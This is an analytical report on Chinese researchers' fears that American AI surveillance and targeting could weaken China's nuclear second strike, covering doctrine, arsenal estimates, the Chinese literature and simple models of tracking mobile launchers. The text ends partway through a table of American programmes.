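# Chinese fears that AI could weaken China's nuclear second strike and strategic stability with the United States

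## China's retaliatory force and the idea of asymmetric strategic stability

China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and has always kept far fewer of them than the United States or Russia. Its strategy depends on enough of them surviving a nuclear attack for China to strike back, because the prospect of retaliation should deter anyone from attacking. Chinese military and civilian researchers now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken this deterrent by helping the United States find Chinese missiles and submarines, destroy them before launch and intercept any missiles that were still launched. This worry extends an older one about American sensors, precision weapons and missile defences.

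### Second strike and survivability

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. It deters because an attacker that cannot be sure of destroying every opposing weapon risks losing its own cities and bases. Tong Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that China has sought this capability for decades to secure mutual vulnerability with the United States, in which neither side can prevent the other's nuclear retaliation.

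Chinese planners worry most about a counterforce attack, meaning one on nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. A small arsenal depends far more than a large one on survivability, the likelihood that a weapon or command system still works after an attack. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) gives a figure of about twenty Chinese missiles that could reach the continental United States in the mid-1990s. Suppose an attack has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each missile, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, and a cautious attacker would hold back. If better intelligence raises the kill rate to 99 per cent, the chance that at least one survives falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. For a force of 1,000 missiles, the same improvement cuts the expected number of survivors from 100 to 10,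 and retaliation with ten missiles would still be catastrophic.

The example is illustrative, and its assumptions favour the small force. A breakthrough in tracking would expose many launchers at once, so their chances of survival would not be independent, and an attacker facing 1,000 missiles would need far more warheads to reach the same kill rate. Missile defence widens the gap further. Li Bin, a nuclear expert at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* that if a first strike leaves China with very few weapons, the United States needs only a few interceptors to deal with them.

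Chinese experts disagree about how many missiles must get through American defences. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that uncertainty is enough, since no American president could be confident that a first strike had destroyed every Chinese missile. Some of the Chinese experts whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed in 2014 set a higher standard. One thought that American leaders would have to be certain of Chinese retaliation, and another that at least ten missiles would have to get through. At an unofficial dialogue around the same time, a Chinese participant suggested that China's missiles should always outnumber American interceptors by 100, which would require China to add a missile for every interceptor the United States added.

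### No first use

China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first makes survivability matter still more, because China has to plan on being hit before it retaliates. Beijing made the pledge on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, and its defence ministry still says it applies "at any time and under any circumstances". China also promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. Doctrinal texts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describe only one nuclear campaign, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack.

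China's peacetime practice is consistent with the pledge. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) think that China stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the latest Nuclear Notebook survey of China's arsenal. The Chinese government describes a "moderate" level of alert, which the Central Military Commission, the top military body, would raise under nuclear threat. Outside analysts have pieced together six alert stages, from day-to-day readiness to a formal launch order. To retaliate, China would therefore need its storage sites, transport units and links to Beijing, as well as its missiles, to keep working while warheads moved to their launchers.

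In the mid-2000s, Chinese strategists debated whether China's no-first-use pledge should hold if an enemy used conventional weapons against the country's nuclear forces or a target such as the Three Gorges Dam. The government kept the pledge but left unclear whether it would apply after such attacks, and Cunningham and Fravel read the ambiguity as a deliberate deterrent. Some of their interviewees said the government had already decided how it would respond and would not publish the decision. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Kristensen and colleagues nonetheless find little evidence that the government has departed from the policy. The ambiguity about conventional attacks matters because much of the Chinese concern about American sensors and AI involves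 conventional strikes on nuclear targets.

### How China protected a small force

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues that the size and shape of the force have followed Chinese leaders' judgements about their main adversary, and that the force of the 1980s was developed with the Soviet Union as the main adversary. That force had few long-range missiles, and they were slow to launch. The DF-5, China's first missile able to reach the continental United States, used liquid fuel that crews had to load before firing, and both the missile and the fuel stores were vulnerable during loading.

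China first protected its nuclear weapons through secrecy, which Li calls "quantitative ambiguity." It did not disclose how many weapons it had, so no adversary could be confident of having found them all. This method fails as the adversary's detection improves. According to Li, American detection did improve, and China turned to mobile weapons.

PLA doctrine called the underlying aim "close defence", which at first meant concealment and later mobility. The DF-31, the first Chinese intercontinental missile on a road-mobile launcher (a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile), appeared in 2006. Its solid fuel removed the long wait before launch. Its range of about 7,200 kilometres was too short to reach the continental United States, and China has since retired it in favour of longer-range versions and the larger DF-41. The launchers could hide in mountains. Kristensen and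 colleagues judge that, with launchers in tunnels across a wide area, even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles.

China had more difficulty with submarines. Its first ballistic missile submarine, the Type 092, had so many technical problems that it never made a deterrent patrol. The Type 094 that followed began near-continuous patrols in 2021, according to the Pentagon, but its early boats were far noisier than the quietest American and Russian submarines.

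In March 2020, China began building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90, each roughly three kilometres from its neighbours. China is also adding 30 silos for the DF-5 in mountainous country further south and east. Satellites can locate the silos, but an attacker would have to use at least one accurate weapon on each, and the three northern fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. The silos also suit a faster posture that the PLA calls early-warning counterstrike, in which China would launch in retaliation after sensors detect an incoming attack and before it lands.

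### The force in 2026

The Notebook puts China's stockpile at about 620 warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the same figure for January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. The two estimates share authors, so they are not independent. The Pentagon's December 2025 report put the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024.

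The figures beside it in the table come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has since updated for 2026.

| | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads | Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 620 | 34 |

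All the figures in the table are estimates. The last official American count was 3,748 warheads in September 2023, and the commander of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600, somewhat more than the table shows. Russia has mostly been renewing an old force, and *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes this decades-long replacement effort as nearly complete.

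Land-based missiles make up most of China's nuclear force. The PLA's Rocket Force, which controls most Chinese nuclear missiles, has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, including silos that may still be empty. SIPRI counts more such launchers in China than in either Russia or the United States. The Rocket Force has missiles for over 300 of its launchers, and these missiles could deliver more than 400 warheads. China has about 100 more warheads for the DF-26, a missile with a range of roughly 4,000 kilometres that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Its six Type 094 submarines have twelve launch tubes each. The bomber force is small, with perhaps twenty H-6N aircraft and up to twenty air-launched ballistic missiles for them.

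Some of this rests on inference. The Notebook can match the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of those silos, but the Notebook's own search of commercial satellite images found no widespread loading. The submarines' newer missile, the JL-3, can reach the north-western United States from northern Chinese waters, but it cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, where much of the fleet would probably shelter in wartime.

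China's arsenal is growing, but the pace is uncertain. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, published in November 2026, notes that this would require China to add warheads several times faster than it did in 2025, when SIPRI estimates it added about 20. Days later, President Trump said that China would "catch us within 10 years" (Tang 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). Published estimates do not support his claim. Even the Pentagon's old projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035, which its recent reports have dropped, is less than half the current American stockpile.

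### Stability between unequal arsenals

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. The term comes from American and Soviet debates during the Cold War, and Chinese authors draw heavily on that literature. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (Kaufman and Waidelich, 2023), a survey of about four dozen Chinese texts for the American research organisation CNA, found that most of the texts divide strategic stability into two parts, as Western authors do.

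Crisis stability is the absence of a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Either side can have this incentive, because the stronger power may think it can disarm the weaker, and the weaker may fear losing its weapons unless it fires them. Zou Zhibo and Liu Wei of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences stress communication channels that let two governments de-escalate a crisis. Yang Yuan, a scholar at the academy's university, looks at the risk that a conventional war turns nuclear.

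Arms race stability exists when neither side has a strong incentive to enlarge its arsenal in response to the other's. Luo Xi, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, says it is high when one country's new weapons do not easily cause its adversary to build more. Zou and Liu add that arms development should be "limited and transparent". China's own practice is in tension with transparency, since the country has never published the size of its arsenal and for years relied on others not knowing it.

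Chinese authors call the Cold War balance symmetric because the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with roughly equivalent forces. Hu Gaochen of Tsinghua University describes India and Pakistan the same way. Chinese authors usually describe China's relationship with the United States as asymmetric strategic stability, meaning that the arsenals are unequal but the relationship is stable because the smaller side can still retaliate. Western authors rarely use the phrase, though they have long discussed the idea that a small force can deter a large one.

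In this view, if enough Chinese weapons would survive any attack, the United States gains nothing from striking first, however many warheads it has left. China therefore does not need to match the American total, and none of the texts that Kaufman and Waidelich surveyed called for parity. A "medium" nuclear power can accept inferiority and keep its no-first-use pledge as long as both sides remain vulnerable, which requires each to refrain from undermining the other's deterrent. In practice, this mostly constrains the stronger side, which has the means to undermine the other's. If the stronger side does not hold back, the weaker one must upgrade its forces to restore the balance, and an arms race follows.

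The United States has never settled whether to accept China's ability to retaliate. Li describes one American school that treats it as "a fact of life" and another that thinks the United States should not tolerate it. The second school favours damage limitation, which means reducing the harm from an opponent's retaliation by destroying its weapons before launch or intercepting them afterwards. American officials also worry that a China confident in its nuclear deterrent would take more risks with conventional force, around Taiwan for instance. This "stability-instability paradox" is a serious objection, because an arrangement that makes nuclear war less likely could make a smaller war more likely. Li thinks only the United States can answer whether China's limited force deters it.

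The condition is also hard to apply. An American sensor that tracks mobile launchers to protect aircraft carriers from conventional missiles will also detect nuclear launchers, and with a missile like the DF-26, the conventional and nuclear launchers may look alike. A Chinese planner could count that sensor as a breach of restraint even if its American designer never thought about China's deterrent.

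### Two meanings of strategic stability

Chinese scholars use "strategic stability" in two senses, according to Li. His own school, which includes technical experts and military scholars such as Lu Yin, uses it narrowly to mean low incentives to launch a nuclear attack or enter an arms race. The other school, in which he places Men Honghua of Tongji University, uses it to mean the overall stability of relations between states, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. Li thinks the broader view has more influence among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners.

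Zhao writes that many Chinese nuclear experts have largely accepted the Western term, but that the country's political leaders never have. For the leaders, a stable relationship means above all that the United States accepts the legitimacy of China's political system, coexists peacefully with it and respects what Beijing calls its core interests. Kaufman and Waidelich found the narrow meaning in most of the texts they studied, as one would expect from a sample made up largely of deterrence specialists.

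After President Biden and Xi Jinping met by video in November 2021, the American national security adviser said that the two countries would look to begin discussions on strategic stability. Nearly three years later, according to Zhao, official talks had made little progress, and Chinese officials were saying more and more clearly that the political relationship had to come first. Fear of losing the second strike concerns strategic stability in the narrow sense, so a technical agreement that reassured specialists might not address the leaders' complaint. Zhao argues that China's recent nuclear policy owes more to the leaders' political aims than to military-technical calculation.

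### Fears older than AI

Chinese alarm about American technology goes back at least to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 programme of space-based missile defence. It grew in the late 1990s, when the United States turned to land- and sea-based interceptors to protect its own territory, and again after 2001, when the Bush administration adopted a "new triad" that joined missile defence and conventional strike weapons to the nuclear force. The United States has usually replied that its homeland defences are not directed at China. Chinese experts whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed accepted that the system was meant to stop missiles, but not that North Korea was the only reason for building it in East Asia. They thought its radars and interceptors far exceeded what was needed to stop North Korean missiles.

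China responded slowly to these programmes. As Zhao notes, it did not greatly expand its arsenal after 1983 or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, so the fear alone cannot explain the speed of the present build-up.

In the 2014 interviews, conducted before AI became a common subject, Chinese experts ranked missile defence as the greatest danger. They were divided on conventional prompt global strike, an American programme for non-nuclear weapons that could hit distant targets quickly, but most did not believe that it made a disarming attack more feasible. A very fast and accurate missile is of little use against a launcher whose position is unknown, and they thought that American intelligence could not locate enough of China's mobile and concealed missiles.

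Chinese experts were not entirely confident in their country's retaliatory force. They saw the greatest threat in the combination of precision weapons and missile defence with better surveillance and the ability to share its results quickly across the world. One scholar at the Academy of Military Sciences worried about aircraft that would carry sensors, electronic warfare equipment and weapons together, so that they could find a mobile missile and destroy it before China could notice the search and move the launcher. In 2014 this was still a worry about the future, because the missiles were difficult to find. Chinese writers on AI are concerned above all that finding them may become easier.

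## Who writes about this in China and what their writing can show

Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons comes mainly from researchers in the armed forces, engineers in the defence industry, and scholars at universities and think tanks. Hardly any of them have a say in the size or posture of China's arsenal, and they can publish only what censors allow. Their articles are still the largest body of public evidence about Chinese fears, because the government has published almost nothing on how AI might affect its nuclear forces.

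### Authors and institutions

The table lists institutions roughly in order of their formal ties to China's leaders, closest first. Formal ties are an imperfect guide to influence.

| Institution | Answers to | Example of writing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Academy of Military Sciences | Central Military Commission | Two researchers' scenario of much faster American nuclear decisions |
| National University of Defense Technology | Central Military Commission | Zhu Qichao's 2025 article on the weaponisation of AI |
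| *PLA Daily* | Central Military Commission | A 2021 article on AI as a "key variable" for global strategic stability |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations | Ministry of State Security | Yang Nan's 2025 article, in the institutes' journal, on American AI armaments |
| Shanghai Institutes for International Studies | Shanghai city government | Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao's 2025 article, in the institutes' journal, on American military AI |
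| Center for International Security and Strategy | Tsinghua University | Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng's 2018 report on AI and international security |
| Fudan Development Institute | Fudan University | A 2024 assessment of the first talks on AI between the Chinese and American governments |

The Academy of Military Sciences works on strategy and doctrine for the whole PLA, and the National University of Defense Technology trains officers and develops military technology. *PLA Daily* is the armed forces' newspaper. Its editors are unlikely to print an article that contradicts policy, but a signed article is still its authors' own argument.

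PLA authors also write under a standing instruction from Xi Jinping and the Central Military Commission, which he chairs, to make "intelligentisation" a top priority. The PLA uses the word to mean building its forces around AI. Much of the military literature is therefore about how China can use AI, with the danger from American AI as a secondary subject. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Commission's science and technology body, spoke of a "profound military revolution" and urged the PLA to seize the opportunity.

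The Tsinghua centre is part of a university, but its founding director, Fu Ying, was a vice foreign minister, and its researchers often talk to American counterparts. Jiang Tianjiao, who co-wrote the article in the Shanghai journal, is a scholar at Fudan. Civilian scholars like these write more about stability and escalation than the engineers do, and some expect Americans to read their work.

The engineers are easy to overlook because they publish in technical journals. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a study for SIPRI, found American systems prominent in papers from across the defence research world. Her list of institutions includes China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, the Academy of Military Sciences, civilian universities, and the foreign ministry's China Foreign Affairs University. The ministry's think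 tank, the China Institute of International Studies, is not on her list, although its views would be a better guide to the ministry's thinking than those of most university scholars.

### Surveys of the literature

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the oldest and most systematic survey. It applies the same framework to 58 journal articles written between 2016 and 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities, recording what each argued about AI's effect on military capabilities and strategic stability. CSET studied specialists' articles because it considered high-level Chinese plans a poor guide to what the PLA is really developing, and because sceptics can dismiss such plans as "cheap talk".

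The specialists expected AI to improve the detection and targeting of military forces and to undermine strategic stability, both in general and between China and the United States. Their most common reasons were that it would raise the risk of miscalculation or escalation and weaken the ability to retaliate. They worried in particular that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems to attack or leave it less time to respond. They mostly attributed these risks to an anti-ship missile (the AGM-158C), software that finds and exploits security flaws automatically, and programs for decision support and training. None of these is a tool for finding hidden missiles, the main subject of more recent discussion.

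Su and Yuan's annotated bibliography, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), quotes Chinese authors at length in Chinese and English and arranges the passages by theme. The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, commissioned it alongside similar papers on Russia, France and Britain, with money from the US State Department's arms control bureau. The quotations show the range of opinion well, but not how common each opinion is.

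Their views differ widely. One author whom Su and Yuan quote thinks machine learning could produce "unilateral guaranteed destruction", in which only the side with better AI could be sure of destroying the other. Others think better information would make a surprise attack less likely and so make the relationship more stable. Another notes that the main nuclear powers had not openly adopted AI in their nuclear systems, and treats most of the dangers as future possibilities. The authors largely agree that AI should assist nuclear commanders and that humans should keep the final decision.

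SIPRI has followed the subject since at least 2019. Its *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, from October 2025, deals with rules for all nuclear states rather than surveying Chinese opinion. Saalman's February 2026 study compares official statements, technical literature and media reports from China, India and the United States. She found Chinese experts worried that AI could weaken deterrence, speed up arms races and lower the barrier to nuclear use, while also pursuing many of the same capabilities. She also found optimists. Zhang Dongdong, a scholar at Dalian Maritime University, argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and help inspectors verify arms control agreements.

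On 23 November 2026, the *New York Times* published the largest review so far. Its reporter Chris Buckley went through more than 100 recent studies by military and civilian researchers and interviewed experts and former American officials. According to udn's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保*, a Taiwanese account of the review, the Chinese researchers were highly wary of American plans to use AI in nuclear systems. They thought a breakthrough could let the United States find, track and attack nuclear weapons faster and more precisely, and they feared that China would fall behind in applying the same technology. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) also focuses on the search for missiles.

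The collection also includes a 2026 warning from two Chinese military institutes that AI could amplify false information and mislead decision-makers, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. This danger would exist even if the United States had no AI. The review's best-known item is an estimate by two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences that AI could cut the time for American nuclear decisions to 90 seconds. The estimate describes a scenario, not an existing system.

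These surveys overlap. Su and Yuan were both at SIPRI, which also published Saalman's study. All three draw on the 2018 Tsinghua report by Chen and Zhu, and both works include the same passage from it, one as a quotation and the other as a paraphrase. In that passage, Chen and Zhu argued that AI would be dangerous even if it only weakened the credibility of retaliation without destroying the basis of deterrence. The passage deserves attention, but it comes from one report, even though it appears in both works.

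The surveys probably also make the fear look more common than it is, because experts who think AI doesn't matter much for nuclear weapons have less reason to write about it. Some dissent does get published, such as a 2020 article by Jia Zifang and Wang Dong in a Peking University journal. Yuan (2026), a later overview in *China and AI-Military Integration*, gives a calmer picture than the headlines about the *Times* review, describing general confidence among Chinese experts that strategic stability can survive. They reason that AI is still in limited use, and that nuclear states protect their retaliatory forces by hardening, hiding and duplicating them.

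### From AI in general to American programmes

Some of the concerns now attached to AI appeared in Chinese journals before AI became a common subject there. An article from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, cites a 2018 essay in which Zhang Yan, of the PLA's National Defense University, argued that conventional precision weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. It also cites a 2019 article in a Chinese security journal on the growing American ability to detect, track and attack missiles, which the author thought was weakening mutual vulnerability. Both pieces are mainly about sensors, guidance and information networks.

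Articles that did focus on AI in those years tended to treat it as a general problem for nuclear states. In 2019, Luo Yi argued in the magazine *World Affairs* that AI might raise the risk of nuclear war. In 2020, three authors in the technical journal *Cruise Missiles* examined AI's effect on nuclear weapons and warned that a state with advanced reconnaissance could find and destroy an opponent's mobile and concealed launchers. Chen and Zhu were more specific, saying that American work on tracking mobile launchers had already made China and Russia more concerned about their ability to retaliate.

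By 2025, Chinese papers on the subject named the United States in their titles. Ding and Jiang wrote on how American military AI affects strategic stability between the two countries, and Yang Nan on the state of American AI armaments. According to Yuan's summary of Ding and Jiang, AI surveillance could let the United States locate Chinese launch facilities on land and at sea, exposing them to long-range conventional and nuclear strikes. AI would also improve early warning for American missile defences. The experts whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed in 2014 doubted that American surveillance was good enough to locate China's launch facilities, and AI is now the reason to think it might become good enough.

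The 2026 studies examine specific American organisations in more detail. Chinese missile researchers are watching US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear missiles and has said it wants to use AI to improve its decision-making. Other analysts study how the American military uses AI to coordinate conventional forces and choose targets.

This has been mainly a change of emphasis. CSET found authors discussing named American systems before 2020, and Chinese journals still print general articles about AI in war. American openness may explain part of the change. Saalman found that the United States publishes the most official material on AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second, so a Chinese researcher looking for a real programme to analyse will usually find an American one.

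### Commentary as evidence

Chinese articles are good evidence of what their authors think American AI can do, or at least of what they want others to think, but weak evidence of what it can actually do. CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, judging by public reporting, and sometimes relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investment and forces. CSET compared this overestimation with the "missile gap", the widespread but false American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, which helped to justify a large American build-up. A mistaken Chinese fear could have a similar effect, so its accuracy and its influence need separate evidence.

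Much of the reasoning is also borrowed from Western writing. Two PLA analysts quoted by Su and Yuan took their list of nuclear uses for AI from a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson, and Saalman says that Western writing informs the Chinese academic analyses generally. An American who cites a PLA article as proof that Beijing fears AI tracking may therefore be citing an American or British argument in translation. CSET advised the United States to think carefully before building an AI system to track China's mobile launchers, and cited a 2018 paper from RAND, an American research organisation, on the risk. The fear may still be sincere, since Chinese authors may repeat a Western argument because they find it convincing, but similar arguments in the two countries are not independent confirmation of each other.

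Authors may also have an interest in making the American threat look serious. CSET found that Chinese experts often used the gap with the United States to justify faster research and more investment in AI weapons. An engineer whose laboratory works on intelligent missiles, for example, benefits when American missiles look formidable. According to Clubic, the Rocket Force is studying how AI could help its own ballistic and hypersonic missiles get past defences, and a paper on the American threat could easily introduce a proposal for such work. The threat may still be real, but this motive is a reason to discount the most dramatic claims. CSET's survey also served a policy purpose, since CSET used the findings to recommend that Washington restrict the PLA's access to data, skilled people and advanced chips.

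The hardest inference is from an author's views to the government's. Sun Chenghao, of the Tsinghua centre, told the *Times* that these risks carry considerable weight in China's strategic calculations. He said that China has to assess whether, in an extreme case, the United States might use AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken its ability to retaliate. Sun is well placed to know what Chinese specialists discuss, but he was speaking to an American newspaper, and a Chinese scholar who would like American restraint has good reason to call the danger serious. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the review contains no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already locate China's missiles.

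Even careful authors can blur the line between Beijing's views and those of individual scholars. Yuan introduces his account of the American threat with the words "From Beijing's perspective". He then says that American military AI would undermine crisis stability and drive an arms race, but the footnote contains only the placeholder "Chinese sources here". For his next claim, that American AI could expose China's launch facilities and upset the nuclear balance, he cites Ding and Jiang's article, which is respectable scholarship but gives the view of two academics.

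The literature does show that researchers in the PLA, the defence industry and the universities have published versions of the same worry over at least eight years, and that censors have allowed it. An adviser who wanted to raise the danger with China's leaders could draw on this published work. Other evidence, such as orders, budgets and deployments, is needed to tell whether the leaders accept the argument and whether it has changed what they build. If Zhao is right about the weight of political aims, the experts' worries may have little influence on decisions.

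### What official documents say

China's official texts discuss AI at length and the nuclear force in general terms, but they rarely discuss the two together. The State Council's 2017 national AI plan makes only one brief nuclear reference, to the security of nuclear power, and an action plan for the AI industry from the same year makes none. *Science of Military Strategy*, a 2020 PLA text, covers deterrence but gives few concrete details of the nuclear command system.

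The government has said more about control over weapons. In a 2021 position paper, it told the United Nations that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", without saying which systems it meant. According to Su and Yuan, in the paper China also objects to the use of AI against its sovereignty and territorial security, which they read as a possible red line. Citing the same paper, Yuan says that Beijing wants agreements against using AI-enabled weapons to attack other countries' strategic assets. That would be the closest thing to an official statement on AI and survivability, but it may be his interpretation, because he and Su did not include the proposal when they set out the paper's main points in 2023.

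In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement covers who decides to launch and would not stop either country from using AI to look for the other's missiles.

China's arms control white paper of November 2025 discusses nuclear forces and military AI in separate passages. In the first, the government says that it is building capabilities in "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response", and that its weapons must be able to survive. In the second, it says that military AI should remain under human control and comply with international law. Saalman notes that this passage returns to the broad phrase "relevant weapons systems" and does not mention nuclear weapons. The list of nuclear capabilities is almost the same as the one in the 2015 defence white paper, although Chinese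 experts built up a literature on AI and the second strike in the decade between them.

This silence is hard to interpret. Leaders may say nothing because they do not share the experts' fear, or because admitting that China's deterrent may be vulnerable would weaken it. China has also always said little about its nuclear forces. Xi chaired a meeting on the military uses of AI in July 2026, so the top leadership is paying attention to the technology, but public accounts of the meeting do not show whether participants discussed the survival of China's missiles.

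## Finding and striking missiles on land

Much of the Chinese alarm about American AI concerns road-mobile launchers, which have little armour and survive only while an attacker cannot find them. To destroy one, the attacker has to spot it, recognise it, follow it and hit it before it moves away or fires. According to udn, Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, says China fears that AI would let the United States strike as soon as any weapon left its hiding place or began to move.

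### From sensor to strike

In their article on American military AI, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding and Jiang (2025) follow the "observe, orient, decide, act" cycle from American military theory. Observations come from satellites, drones, ground sensors, intercepted communications and public sources.

Each source has gaps. A satellite in low orbit can see a given road for only a few minutes per pass. If each satellite could photograph a stretch of road twice a day, for example, 24 satellites with evenly spaced passes would photograph it every 30 minutes, and 144 would photograph it every five minutes. Radar satellites, unlike ordinary cameras, work at night and through cloud. Drones can watch one area for hours, but over the Chinese interior they would have to survive air defences. Ground sensors can detect a passing heavy vehicle, but someone has to place them near the right road.

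Radio communications can also reveal launchers. Paul Bracken, an American strategist, writes in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) that most countries keep the launch crew and the warhead crew apart for safety, so the warhead crew and its guards add communications that an adversary can monitor. He says an adversary could also follow a convoy using drones, satellites, hacked security cameras, mobile phone cameras and automatic number-plate readers. Police already use number-plate readers to track cars. An American agency would have to break into China's networks to use its cameras.

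AI can help point a sensor, though it changes little about what the sensor can see. In December 2020, the US Air Force let an AI system control a U-2 spy plane's radar on a simulated reconnaissance mission.

AI can help more with fusion, the matching of reports from different sensors by time and place. A blurred radar image of a large vehicle or a burst of radio traffic is weak evidence of a launcher on its own, but the two together are much stronger if they come from the same road at the same minute. Fusion software can also keep tracking a launcher that leaves one sensor's view if another sensor picks it up. People can do this matching and tracking for a few vehicles, but not for every lorry in a province.

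Recognition is the step most similar to civilian AI. Engineers train a program on labelled images to identify launchers, or on months of ordinary activity to flag anything unusual, such as vehicles gathering at a garrison gate. Both methods depend on the training examples, so a program trained on the Rocket Force's peacetime activity may misclassify its activity in war, when launchers leave their bases and change their routines.

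After detecting a missile, the attacker has to strike it. Cueing means using a sensor with wide but imprecise coverage to direct a narrower one, for example sending a drone to inspect a valley where a satellite has detected a convoy. Software can issue the cue within seconds, but the drone still has to fly there. The weapon could be a bomb, a conventional missile or a nuclear warhead. In a 2023 thesis, Major Ryan Kerns of the US Air Force proposed using hypersonic weapons, which are fast and can manoeuvre, supported by surveillance and machine learning. He thought they could solve the problem of enemy mobile targets, and that the United States might not need to build its own road-mobile intercontinental missile, according to Air University's *Mobile Nuclear Posture, CONUS Deployment Constraints, and Movement Security*. The thesis is one officer's proposal and does not describe a weapon in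 service.

### How far a launcher can travel

The longer a weapon takes to arrive after the last sighting of a mobile launcher, the larger the area in which the launcher could be. In a simple model, a launcher that drives at speed v for a time t can be anywhere within a circle of radius vt, which has an area of π(vt)². At 40 kilometres per hour, it can be up to 20 kilometres away after 30 minutes, somewhere within about 1,257 square kilometres. After five minutes, a sixth of that time, it can be at most 3.3 kilometres away, within about 35 square kilometres, or a thirty-sixth of the area.

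If a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, three warheads would cover the smaller circle, but the larger one would take at least 45. No attacker could fire 45 warheads at each of a hundred launchers. A country with 1,770 deployed warheads could fire three at each, though this would use 300 of them.

The circle exaggerates the area because a launcher cannot drive everywhere. On a single road with no turn-offs, it would be somewhere within a 40-kilometre stretch after 30 minutes, or within a stretch of less than seven kilometres after five minutes. A launcher can also hide in a tunnel, but an attacker who sees it go in knows which tunnel to hit.

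The delay also includes steps that AI does not shorten. Suppose that confirmation by another sensor takes ten minutes, analysis ten, a decision five and the weapon's flight fifteen. The launcher has 40 minutes to move and could be anywhere within an area of about 2,230 square kilometres. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the area falls by 40 per cent, to about 1,340 square kilometres, which the attacker still could not cover. To do much better, the attacker would need more sensors, faster weapons, or weapons that can receive a new position or search for the launcher while in flight.

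### False alarms

Even a very accurate detector could give an attacker a list made up mostly of false alarms. If 100 launchers were on the roads among 100,000 similar vehicles, a detector that recognised 99 per cent of the launchers and mistook 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers would find 99 launchers and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

Better AI could shorten that list. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms, and half of the vehicles it flagged would be launchers. A second check can help as much. If another sensor is as accurate as the original detector and makes unrelated mistakes, both will flag about 98 launchers and only ten other vehicles. A second photograph from the same camera would be much less useful, because a lorry that looks like a launcher once will probably look like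 one again. Radar images and radio intercepts are less likely to repeat the camera's mistakes.

Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more launchers. A detector that recognises each of 100 launchers with 99 per cent probability has about a 37 per cent chance of recognising them all. If two such detectors must agree, the chance is about 13 per cent. An attacker trying to disarm China would have to choose between wasting weapons on lorries and risking that a few missiles survive to retaliate.

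These figures favour the attacker because they are calculated as if every launcher were in the open. If 60 of the 100 were in tunnels, even a perfect detector would find only 40.

### The American programmes that Chinese authors cite

Ding and Jiang name American projects to support their argument. Jia and Wang (2020) cite the U-2 experiment but draw a very different conclusion in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, a paper on how AI affects the form of war. The table sorts the projects by public status.

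| Project | What it does | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, begun in April 2017 | Analyses large amounts of video to identify possible targets | Fielded |
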